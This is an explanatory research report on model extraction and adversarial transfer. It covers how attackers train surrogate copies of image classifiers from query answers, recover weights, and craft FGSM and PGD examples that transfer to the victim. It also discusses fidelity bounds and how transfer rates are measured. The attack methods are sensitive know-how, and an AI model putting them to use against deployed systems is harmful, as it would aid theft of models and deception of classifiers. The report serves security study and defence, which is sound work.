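# How surrogate fidelity and architecture match affect adversarial transfer to a stolen model

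## What a stolen surrogate is and how an attack transfers from it

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a local copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker who cannot see inside a model (the victim) can combine the two by training a copy of it (the surrogate), using the copy to compute adversarial examples, and sending them to the victim. The victim often misclassifies them too, an effect called transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, first carried out the whole sequence against a remotely hosted neural network, and later researchers have tried to find out what makes one surrogate better than another for this attack.

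Extraction covers only attacks that go through the prediction interface. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on privacy in machine learning, makes this distinction and classes taking the model file itself as direct model theft. An attacker who has the file has the victim itself and doesn't need anything to transfer. Extraction yields only an approximation, so whether an attack transfers depends on how good the approximation is and in what respect.

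### Classifiers and the input gradient

Most of the measurements concern classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and assigns a score to each of $K$ classes. The last layer of a neural network puts out raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

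For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the model's label for the input. Some services return only that label (a hard label), while others return the probabilities of all classes (a soft label).

A loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct class $y$ is $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is about 0.4 if the first class above is correct and about 2.4 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss over many examples.

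An attacker uses the same function but holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attacker chooses the change using the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, computes all of these rates in one pass.

Computing the input gradient requires the weights of every layer. An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and weights and can compute the gradient directly, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of model stealing, describes two ways for a black-box attacker to work without the victim's weights. The attacker can approximate the victim's gradient from its responses and use that to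 optimise each adversarial example, or can train a surrogate. The surrogate gives the attacker white-box access, but to a different model from the victim. With a surrogate, the queries are concentrated in training, and the attacker can then craft as many examples as they like without querying the victim.

The literature also uses "surrogate" more loosely. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the word for any model whose parameters the attacker can read, and its attacker makes the adversarial examples without querying the victim. A public model that has never had any contact with the victim would qualify. In this report, a surrogate is a model trained on the victim's answers, so results about surrogates in the looser sense may not apply directly.

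### From a gradient to an adversarial example

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget: up where the gradient is positive, down where it is negative.

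Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has $n$ pixels and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM images at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Random noise of the same size would have very little effect, because the changes it makes to the score cancel out on average. The effect depends almost entirely on the direction of the change, which an attacker without the victim's weights doesn't know.

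In a linear two-class model the FGSM step is exactly the worst change within the budget. In a deep network the gradient is only reliable close to the point where the attacker computed it, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

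The operator $\Pi$ projects the result back into the budget around the original image whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do significantly better. But their finding is about the model that supplies the gradients, and an attacker who pushes a surrogate's loss as high as possible may be exploiting a quirk that the victim doesn't share.

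The budget needs a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and both formulas above work under it. The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. An $L_2$ version of the one-step attack, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists beside the original, divides the gradient $g$ by its length and drops the sign function:

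$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Pixels with steep gradients now move a lot and the rest hardly move. The two kinds of $\epsilon$ are on different scales. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image moves by 0.25, the $L_\infty$ change is 0.25 and the $L_2$ change is 7. Image size also matters within a single norm. Papernot and colleagues point out that their traffic-sign images, which have 3,072 values each, receive almost four times as much total perturbation as 784-pixel digits at the same $L_\infty$ budget.

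So far the attacker has been content with any wrong label. That is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label $t$ in advance and moves the image so as to lower the loss for that label:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t))$$

PGD changes in the same way. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears for a classifier with only two classes, since there is only one wrong answer. With many classes, the distinction matters a good deal for transfer. The survey cites a large-scale 2017 study in which untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, while targeted ones rarely kept their chosen label on the second model. A targeted example can therefore cause the victim to misclassify an input without producing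 the label the attacker chose.

### One image through the three steps

One example input is a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits. The image has 28 by 28 pixels, which are represented by 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The victim model is a digit classifier behind an interface that returns only a label.

The attacker first queries the victim model with images of digits, including the 3 they will later attack. (The attacked image need not be among the queries, but suppose that it is.) The victim labels this image "3", and the attacker adds the image and its label to their own training set. They record the victim's label even when it is wrong. If the victim labels a badly written 3 as a 5, the attacker records it as a 5 too, so the copy can learn the victim's mistakes as well as its skill.

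The attacker then chooses an architecture and trains it on the collected labels in the usual way. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) describe the general process as a loop. The attacker trains the surrogate, uses it to generate synthetic inputs, sends some or all of them to the victim, adds the victim's outputs to the training set, and retrains, repeating these steps until the query budget runs out.

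In the last step, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image of the 3 and applies FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A black background pixel with a positive gradient goes from 0 to 0.25, a dark grey. One with a negative gradient would go to −0.25, which is not a valid pixel value, so the attacker clips it back to 0. A stroke pixel at 0.9 becomes either 0.65 or, after clipping, 1. The result is a 3 on a mottled background, which the attacker submits to the victim.

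In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, the victim classified 89% of the 3s altered at this budget of 0.25 as 8s. The attack was untargeted, so they had not chosen 8 as the wrong label. As they raised $\epsilon$, the victim classified most altered digits of every kind as 4s or 8s, perhaps because networks assign inputs to those classes more readily. A budget of 0.25 is also large compared with the $\epsilon$ of 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". People can still read digits altered this much because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white.

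Current work still uses the same three steps, on other kinds of data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to three victims that classify rows of a table. For each victim, the experimenters fitted a small network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to the victim's soft labels, ran 50 steps of a PGD variant on it, and replayed the altered rows against the victim. They also checked how often surrogate and victim agreed on clean rows, and whether the computed change worked better than random noise of the same size. The noise check is useful because some of the apparent transfer could otherwise be due to the victim's fragility.

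A toy case gives some feel for why an attack direction computed on one model can work on another. Suppose the victim is linear, its $n$ weights all have magnitude $m$, and the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign on a fraction $q$ of the pixels. If the attacker changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction the surrogate gives, the changes with the wrong sign cancel some of the correct ones, and the victim's score moves by $\epsilon m n(2q-1)$. At $q = 0.5$, which is random guessing, the score doesn't move. At $q = 0.6$, the attacker keeps a fifth of the white-box effect and can recover some of the rest with a larger $\epsilon$. The surrogate can therefore be wrong about many pixels and still be useful. Real networks are not linear, though, and the toy case doesn't show how an attacker can raise $q$.

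Adversarial examples can transfer between models even when neither was copied from the other. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five neural networks on separate 10,000-image portions of MNIST, without querying one to train another. Adversarial examples made on one network fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.3$. These networks shared an architecture and a task, which a real attacker may not be able to arrange. Even so, a high transfer rate from a stolen surrogate doesn't by itself show that the stealing helped. To test that, the surrogate should be compared with a model the attacker could have trained without access to the victim.

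### A working copy or a rehearsal target

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance, which call for different copies. A thief wants a working product without the cost of developing one, so the copy should give correct answers, even where the victim model is wrong. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to practise attacks on, so it should respond to small input changes as the victim does and preferably share the victim's mistakes.

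Much of the research on stealing language models is about the first aim. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks that have access only to the victim's text answers. It evaluates the resulting models on several measures, including capability and how closely their behaviour matches the victim's. A copy could do well on both of these measures and still be a poor model for crafting adversarial inputs, or the reverse.

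The large literature on stealing models is separate from the literature on fooling them through a substitute, and rather few experiments measure both theft and transfer on the same surrogate. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and left out work that measured only transfer, because its purpose and evaluation differ from those of theft. They list 12 of the papers they kept as reporting transfer scores.

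Four properties of the extraction are the main candidates for explaining why attacks transfer well. The most intuitive is fidelity, the rate at which surrogate and victim give the same label. Jagielski and colleagues assert that higher fidelity makes more adversarial examples transfer. This is plausible but not certain, because fidelity compares labels and the attack uses gradients. Two models can agree on every ordinary image while their loss gradients near those images point in different directions. The queries are another candidate, since more or better-chosen queries should reveal the victim's behaviour in more of the input space.

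Soft labels may help transfer because they show how close the victim came to another answer. Juuti and colleagues found that soft labels improved transfer, while hard labels were enough for an accurate copy, which suggests that a thief and an attacker need different information from the interface. Early results on architecture conflict. Juuti and colleagues got better transfer when the surrogate shared the victim's architecture, whereas Papernot, Jha and colleagues concluded that the choice of architecture had a limited effect. The effects of fidelity, query count, soft labels and architecture match are also hard to separate, since extra queries, soft labels and a matching architecture may each raise fidelity. If changing one of these three improves transfer, an experimenter still has to work out whether it did so by raising fidelity or in some other way.

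## Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for an attacker copying a model, each harder than the one before. Let $O(x)$ be the victim's class probabilities on an input $x$ and $\hat O(x)$ the surrogate's, so that $\arg\max O(x)$ is the victim's label.

Task accuracy is the easiest goal. The attacker wants the surrogate to give the true label $y$ as often as possible on inputs from the task's own distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$:

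$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_A}\big[\arg\max \hat O(x) = y\big]$$

This formula doesn't include the victim, which only supplies labels. Correct labels from any other source would work as well or better.

Fidelity leaves out the truth and compares the two models:

$$\Pr_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[S(\hat O(x), O(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_F$ is whatever distribution of inputs the attacker cares about, and $S$ tests whether the two models' outputs are similar. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, so the outputs pass if they have the same top class.

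Functional equivalence, the hardest goal, requires $\hat O(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input. Its definition does not depend on an input distribution, and a surrogate that achieves it has 100% fidelity on any inputs and under any similarity test.

A stricter standard would also require identical weights, but queries can't show whether a copy meets it. Most networks in this section use the ReLU function, $\max(0,s)$, which passes on a neuron's weighted sum $s$ if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. Doubling the bias and all the weights into such a neuron, and halving the weights out of it, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. An attacker who wants adversarial examples doesn't need identical weights, because networks with identical outputs also have identical input gradients.

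Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the victim is wrong, and they can differ widely. The smallest victim that Jagielski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was only 29.2% accurate, and their copy agreed with it on every test image. The copy is too inaccurate to be useful as a product, but it is ideal for testing adversarial examples before using them on the victim.

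### Bounds on fidelity

Suppose the victim has accuracy $a_v$ and the surrogate has accuracy $a_s$ on the same inputs. Whenever both are right they agree, because both give the true label. The victim is wrong on a share $1-a_v$ of the inputs and the surrogate on a share $1-a_s$, so both must be right on at least what remains after subtracting the two shares. Fidelity $F$ therefore satisfies

$$F \ge a_v + a_s - 1$$

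Whenever exactly one of them is right they disagree. If one model is right more often than the other, the difference has to consist of inputs on which it alone is right, so

$$F \le 1 - |a_v - a_s|$$

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *MER-Inspector* that the surrogate's error rate is at most the victim's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree, which is one half of this upper bound.

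Two models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 test images make 100 errors each, but their fidelity can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If they never misclassify the same image, they disagree on 200 images and fidelity is 80%. If they misclassify the same 100 images, fidelity is 100% when their wrong labels always match and 90% when they never match. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so fidelity would be between 81% and 82%, depending on how often their wrong labels matched.

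A fidelity figure means little without the accuracies of both models. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82% of images. Agreement is somewhat higher in practice because some images are hard for every model. A fidelity of 95% means that the two models share at least half of their errors, since they can agree on the correct label for at most 90% of images.

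### Which inputs the fidelity refers to

Most experimenters measure fidelity on held-out test data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who plans to build adversarial examples should use perturbed inputs instead, and they measured how much this choice matters.

They used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and gave the attacker the victim's training setup. Only the random initial weights and the random order of the training batches varied. They repeated each run ten times and measured agreement on test images, on FGSM examples made on the victim with $\epsilon = 25/255$ (about 0.1), and on uniform random noise.

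| Inputs | Same initial weights and batch order as victim | Same batch order only | Same initial weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| FGSM examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The paper describes these numbers in one place as agreement among the ten retrained models and in another as fidelity to the victim. Either way, they measure the effect of randomness in training alone. Even the first column is below 100%, because graphics processors introduce small random differences of their own.

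Test accuracy in this setting was about 90%. If both models are that accurate, applying the bounds' reasoning to 93.4% agreement implies that the surrogate repeats between a third and two thirds of the victim's errors. The disagreements also fall mostly on less typical images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class, and by their best measure, nearly all of 90 retrained models agreed on the more typical half.

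The 65% to 74% agreement on adversarial examples measures how often the surrogate and victim give the same label, not how often attacks transfer. Jagielski and colleagues made the examples on the victim, whereas an attacker makes them on the surrogate and sends them to the victim. Agreement also includes cases where the perturbation failed and both models still give the true label. It excludes cases where both models are wrong but choose different labels, which an untargeted attacker would count as successes. The paper doesn't break the figure down, so the corresponding transfer rate could be higher or lower.

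The experiment shows that agreement on test images is a poor predictor of agreement on inputs a short distance away from them. The groups of surrogates in the first and last columns would seem equal on test images alone, where their agreement differs by 0.3 points, but their agreement on adversarial examples differs by 6.5 points.

Fidelity relates directly to transfer when $\mathcal{D}_F$ consists of the adversarial examples that the attacker made on the surrogate and that fool it. Fidelity is then the share of these examples that the victim and surrogate give the same wrong label. The untargeted transfer rate on them is at least as high, because it counts any wrong label from the victim. But the attacker can measure this fidelity only by sending the examples to the victim, and test fidelity doesn't determine it.

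### Copying the victim's mistakes

The 93.4% agreement on Fashion-MNIST leaves open how many of the victim's errors a surrogate picks up. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained three victims and attacked each with 180 surrogates, using hard labels only and at most 45,000 queries. Their method splits fidelity into two rates. Let $r_c$ be the share of the victim's correct answers that the surrogate repeats and $r_e$ the share of its errors that the surrogate repeats. Then

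$$F = a_v\, r_c + (1-a_v)\, r_e$$

The next table gives their results for surrogates that had the victim's architecture and used the full 45,000 queries. SimpleNet is a convolutional network with about 5 million weights, and ResNet-34 has about 21 million. "Pretrained" means the victim's training started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

| Victim | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity | Correct answers copied | Errors copied |
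|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.27% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.49% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

In the middle row, the victim misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images. The surrogate repeated 135 of those errors and classified 452 of the images correctly. Its training started from ImageNet weights and the victim's didn't, which probably explains why the surrogate was three points more accurate. That suits a thief who wants an accurate classifier. But for an attacker who wants to learn the victim's weak spots, the surrogate misses about four-fifths of the victim's natural mistakes, which can't be seen from its fidelity of 93.5%.

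The choice of queries may be part of the reason. The queries were CIFAR-10 training images, and a trained network usually labels its own training images almost perfectly, so the attacker would have seen few of the victim's mistakes. The published figures for ResNet-18 surrogates of the same victim fit this explanation. The share of the victim's errors that the surrogate copied works out at 30% with CIFAR-10 queries and 43% with queries from CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same classes, even though overall fidelity fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. This evidence is weak, since a surrogate that makes more errors will also match more of the victim's by chance. Still, the queries that maximise fidelity may not be the ones that best reveal the victim's errors.

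Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the surrogate's fidelity, and in their results, no surrogate with the victim's architecture had a fidelity above the victim's accuracy. The two numbers are close because, by the formula, fidelity exceeds $a_v$ only if the surrogate repeats more of the victim's errors than it loses of the victim's correct answers. In the middle row, the surrogate repeated 135 errors and lost 146 correct answers. Trained surrogates usually follow this pattern, but the victim's accuracy is not a hard limit. One of Oliynyk and colleagues' own surrogates, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet, reached a fidelity of 91.95% against a victim accuracy of 91.76%, and the perfect copy of a 29%-accurate network has a fidelity of 100%.

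They also tested transfer with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to move an input across a model's decision boundary. Between 0% and 16% of the examples transferred. They suspect that the changes were too small, which is plausible because an example that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary will fail if the victim's boundary lies slightly further out. Two models can evidently agree on most labels even when their boundaries differ by more than these small changes.

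### Victim accuracy and extraction risk

Zhang and colleagues examine the same pattern from the model owner's perspective. They define a model's extraction risk as the highest fidelity an attack on it can achieve, and they look for properties of the victim that predict this risk. They report a correlation of 0.94 between victim accuracy and fidelity across 16 architectures and five image datasets, but call accuracy an empirical measure "without a robust theoretical foundation". Splitting fidelity into $r_c$ and $r_e$ offers a partial explanation. If surrogates copy correct answers much better than errors, a victim with fewer errors is easier to match.

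Their theory concerns a different property, the complexity of what the victim has learned. It assumes a very strong attacker, who has the victim's unlabelled training inputs, architecture, initial weights and full probabilities, and no query limit. It also assumes very wide networks. Training moves each weight of such a network so little that the output is close to a linear function of the total weight change:

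$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + (\theta-\theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the weights $\theta$, which start at $\theta_0$, and not with respect to the input. Its inner products for all pairs of training inputs form a matrix $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel, which records how far adjusting the output on one input also shifts the output on another. If $\Delta$ is the change in the victim's outputs over the course of training, the victim's Model Recovery Complexity is

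$$\Delta^\top \Theta^{-1} \Delta$$

The value is large when the victim learned outputs that are hard to fit with this kernel. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the disagreement between surrogate and victim that has three terms. One counts the training inputs on which the surrogate favours the victim's label by less than a chosen margin, one grows with the Model Recovery Complexity, and one shrinks as the number of training inputs grows. (They describe the complexity as a distance between the victim's weight change and the surrogate's. By their own algebra it is the squared length of the part of the victim's weight change that the training inputs reveal, which isn't the same thing.)

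Zhang and colleagues then tested how often each measure picks the riskier of two models. For models from different architecture families, accuracy was right 90% of the time and complexity 55%, while within a family accuracy was right 54% of the time and complexity 89%. Across three ResNets on CIFAR-10, for example, fidelity fell from 81.4% to 80.3% as victim accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.4%. The derivation of their measure assumes infinitely wide networks, and they had to adjust the kernel matrix before they could invert it stably, so the support for the measure is more empirical than the derivation suggests. They also measured risk only as label agreement on test data and didn't measure transfer.

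### Recovering the weights directly

Randomness in training limits how closely a trained surrogate can match its victim, so Jagielski and colleagues also tried to compute the victim's weights from its outputs, without training. Their victims had a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its output has a constant slope until a neuron switches on or off, when the slope changes abruptly.

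Suppose one neuron contributes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ to the output. Where the neuron switches on or off, the slope changes by 6 along $x_1$ and by 3 along $x_2$, so the magnitudes of the two incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. Moving along both inputs at once changes the slope by 3. It would change by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The attacker can't separate the factor 3 from the weights, but doesn't need to, because rescaling between them doesn't affect the output. The attacker then uses further queries to find which side of the switching point is active and, once the first layer is known, solves linear equations for the second.

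On victims trained on MNIST, the copies agreed with the victim on every test image for networks of up to 50,000 weights and on all but 2 of 10,000 images at 100,000 weights. The attack needed about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. In larger networks, rare numerical errors could corrupt a neuron's bias and every calculation that used the neuron. A hybrid method fixed most of these errors by keeping the recovered first layer, except for a correction to its biases, and training the rest of the network. It raised one badly damaged copy's agreement with the victim from 80% to 99.75%.

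Jagielski and colleagues used the hybrid copies for a transfer test with 20 steps of PGD and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The transfer rate was 100% for every extracted model. Attacks on an exactly functionally equivalent copy must transfer, because the copy effectively gives the attacker white-box access to the victim. The result for the largest MNIST copy, with 400,000 weights, is more informative. It also reached 100% although its test fidelity was 99.31%, so small imperfections need not reduce transfer. But the paper reports no transfer rate for an ordinarily trained surrogate of the same victims. These were small, undefended networks, and a much worse copy might have achieved some of the same transfer.

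### How far weight recovery has come

The 2020 attack needs raw logits in 64-bit precision, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and fewer hidden neurons than inputs. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs, or returning only labels, would break it.

They show that some assumptions about the target network are unavoidable, using the example of a network that returns zero everywhere except in one small box of the input space. If $k$ of the inputs define the box and each can take $p$ values, the box could be in any of $p^k$ places, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. With 256 brightness levels and $k = 10$, the worst case is about $10^{24}$ queries. They also prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even for someone who has both sets of weights. Trained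 networks presumably don't contain such boxes, but any efficient attack has to assume this.

Later researchers have relaxed several of the other assumptions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, trace this work to an attack that Carlini and colleagues presented in 2020 for ReLU networks of any depth. The attack recovers the first layer, removes it mathematically and repeats the procedure on the next. Depth remained an obstacle in practice because small errors in one layer grow in later layers. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) presents the first complete extraction of eight-layer networks, with eight neurons per layer, where earlier attacks could barely extract the first three layers. The relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space, which is a close match but not equality on every input.

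The field has adjusted its definition accordingly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version in which two networks $f$ and $\hat f$ are $(\varepsilon,\xi)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

$$\Pr_x\big[\,|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\xi$$

Functional equivalence is fidelity with a much stricter similarity test. It also depends on the inputs, so an attacker should check which inputs a claim of equivalence covers before expecting perfect transfer.

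Extraction attacks had also long required knowledge of the architecture. Shen and colleagues remove this requirement for fully connected ReLU networks whose raw outputs the attacker can see. They guess the width of a layer, run part of the weight recovery, and look for patterns that distinguish a right guess from a wrong one. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also removes the requirement for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Its attack recovered the exact architecture of every network tested, both from raw outputs and from hard labels.

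All of this still concerns small networks under favourable conditions. Even with privileged access to the victim's gradients and parameters, the attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest synthetic network tested. With Leaky ReLU, a variant that doesn't go completely flat for negative sums, it recovered between 51 and 57 neurons in that layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) states that the efficient black-box attacks depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks, and rules them out for the larger 16-bit convolutional models it studies. Against such models, an attacker limited to queries still has to train a surrogate and accept imperfect fidelity.

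## How transfer is measured

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. It depends on which examples the experimenter counts, how large the changes to the inputs are and which attack computes them. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no agreed way to measure transfer, although accuracy and fidelity have standard definitions.

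### The denominator

Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate to alter 1,000 images. The victim classified 920 of the originals correctly. It misclassifies 600 of the altered images, including 530 whose originals it classified correctly. The surrogate misclassifies 900 of the altered images, and both models misclassify 585.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Victim errors among all crafted images | 600 / 1,000 | 60.0% |
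| Victim errors among images it first got right | 530 / 920 | 57.6% |
| Victim errors among images that fool the surrogate | 585 / 900 | 65.0% |
| Victim accuracy under attack | 400 / 1,000 | 40.0% |

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, count errors among all crafted images. In the example, 70 of those 600 errors are on images that the victim also got wrong before the attack. A less accurate victim makes more of these errors. One victim in their benchmark had undergone adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples to resist them. Its error rate stayed between 39.7% and 40.8% under four attacks whose success rates against VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, ranged from 36.5% to 66.5%. Because the victim's error rate barely changed from one attack to another, most of its errors were probably on images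 that it would misclassify anyway.

Counting only images the victim classified correctly before the attack excludes errors the attack didn't cause. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. All the models are then tested on the same images, but those images are probably easier than average.

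The two 2026 papers report very different success rates from similar experiments. Both use a basic iterated attack on a ResNet-50 surrogate, with a budget of 16/255 and the ImageNet-compatible images common in this research. Wang, Ge and colleagues report a success rate of 15.7% against a Swin transformer, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 6.8%. The choice of images probably explains part of the gap, but the step sizes also differ, and the model versions may differ too.

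*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) defines transfer only for examples that fool the surrogate. This definition suits measuring how well the surrogate stands in for the victim, but it leaves out failures on the surrogate itself. An attack that fools the surrogate on 10 of 1,000 images, and the victim on 9 of those 10, has a transfer rate of 90%. Oliynyk and colleagues write the same idea as a logical implication: if an example fools the surrogate, then it fools the victim. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so averaging it over all images counts failures on the surrogate as transfers. If an attack fools the surrogate on 900 of 1,000 images, and the victim on 585 of those 900, this average is 68.5% instead of 65.0%.

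Fooling the victim model can mean two things. Wang, Ge and colleagues count an attack as successful if the victim's prediction differs from the true label, whereas Katzir and Elovici require it to differ from the victim's prediction on the original image. If the victim labels a cat as a dog both before and after the attack, the attack succeeds only by the first measure.

Accuracy under attack is 100% minus the first rate, and it shows how strong an attack is only when compared with clean accuracy. An accuracy of 40% under attack indicates a strong attack if clean accuracy was 92%, but a very weak one if it was 45%.

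None of these measures accounts for how robust the victim is to attacks in general. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same victim. At a budget of 4/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled one adversarially trained victim 8.4% of the time and another 1.4% of the time, a sixfold difference. White-box PGD fooled them 42.0% and 14.2% of the time, so the normalised rates are 0.20 and 0.10.

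### Budget, attack and goal

Transfer is easier when the perturbation budget is larger and when any wrong label counts as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured both effects using an undefended ResNet-50 surrogate and three undefended victims with other architectures. The table gives average transfer rates for plain PGD and for OPS, which transforms the image before computing gradients and was the strongest attack in the comparison.

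| Goal and budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS fooled the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every row, so the falling rates reflect weaker transfer rather than a failure to find adversarial examples. A researcher using the same surrogate, three victims and attack could report an average transfer rate of 72% or one close to zero.

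An attack's success on the surrogate is generally a poor guide to how well it transfers. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. An iterated version with ten smaller steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, presumably because the extra steps exploit quirks of the surrogate. The transfer rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all examples or only those that fool the surrogate. Under the second measure, the iterated attack's rate is between 36.2% and 36.6%, but FGSM's could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%, because the published totals don't show how many examples fooled both models.

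Better attacks recover the lost transfer. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, raised the iterated attack's success on VGG-16 to 57.9%. A variant that looks for regions where the surrogate's loss is flat reached 87.8%. All of these attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate, so two papers' results can differ by 50 points even if their surrogates are the same.

The number of steps is another arbitrary choice. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, notes that researchers usually run untargeted attacks for 10 steps. When Suya and colleagues let one targeted attack run longer, its success against the victim rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, so an attacker who stopped there would have missed most of the transfer. But against an adversarially trained victim,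 success peaked at around 10 steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept climbing. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success against the victim levels off and comparing them at equal computing time. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a real attacker can't measure the victim's error rate without querying it.

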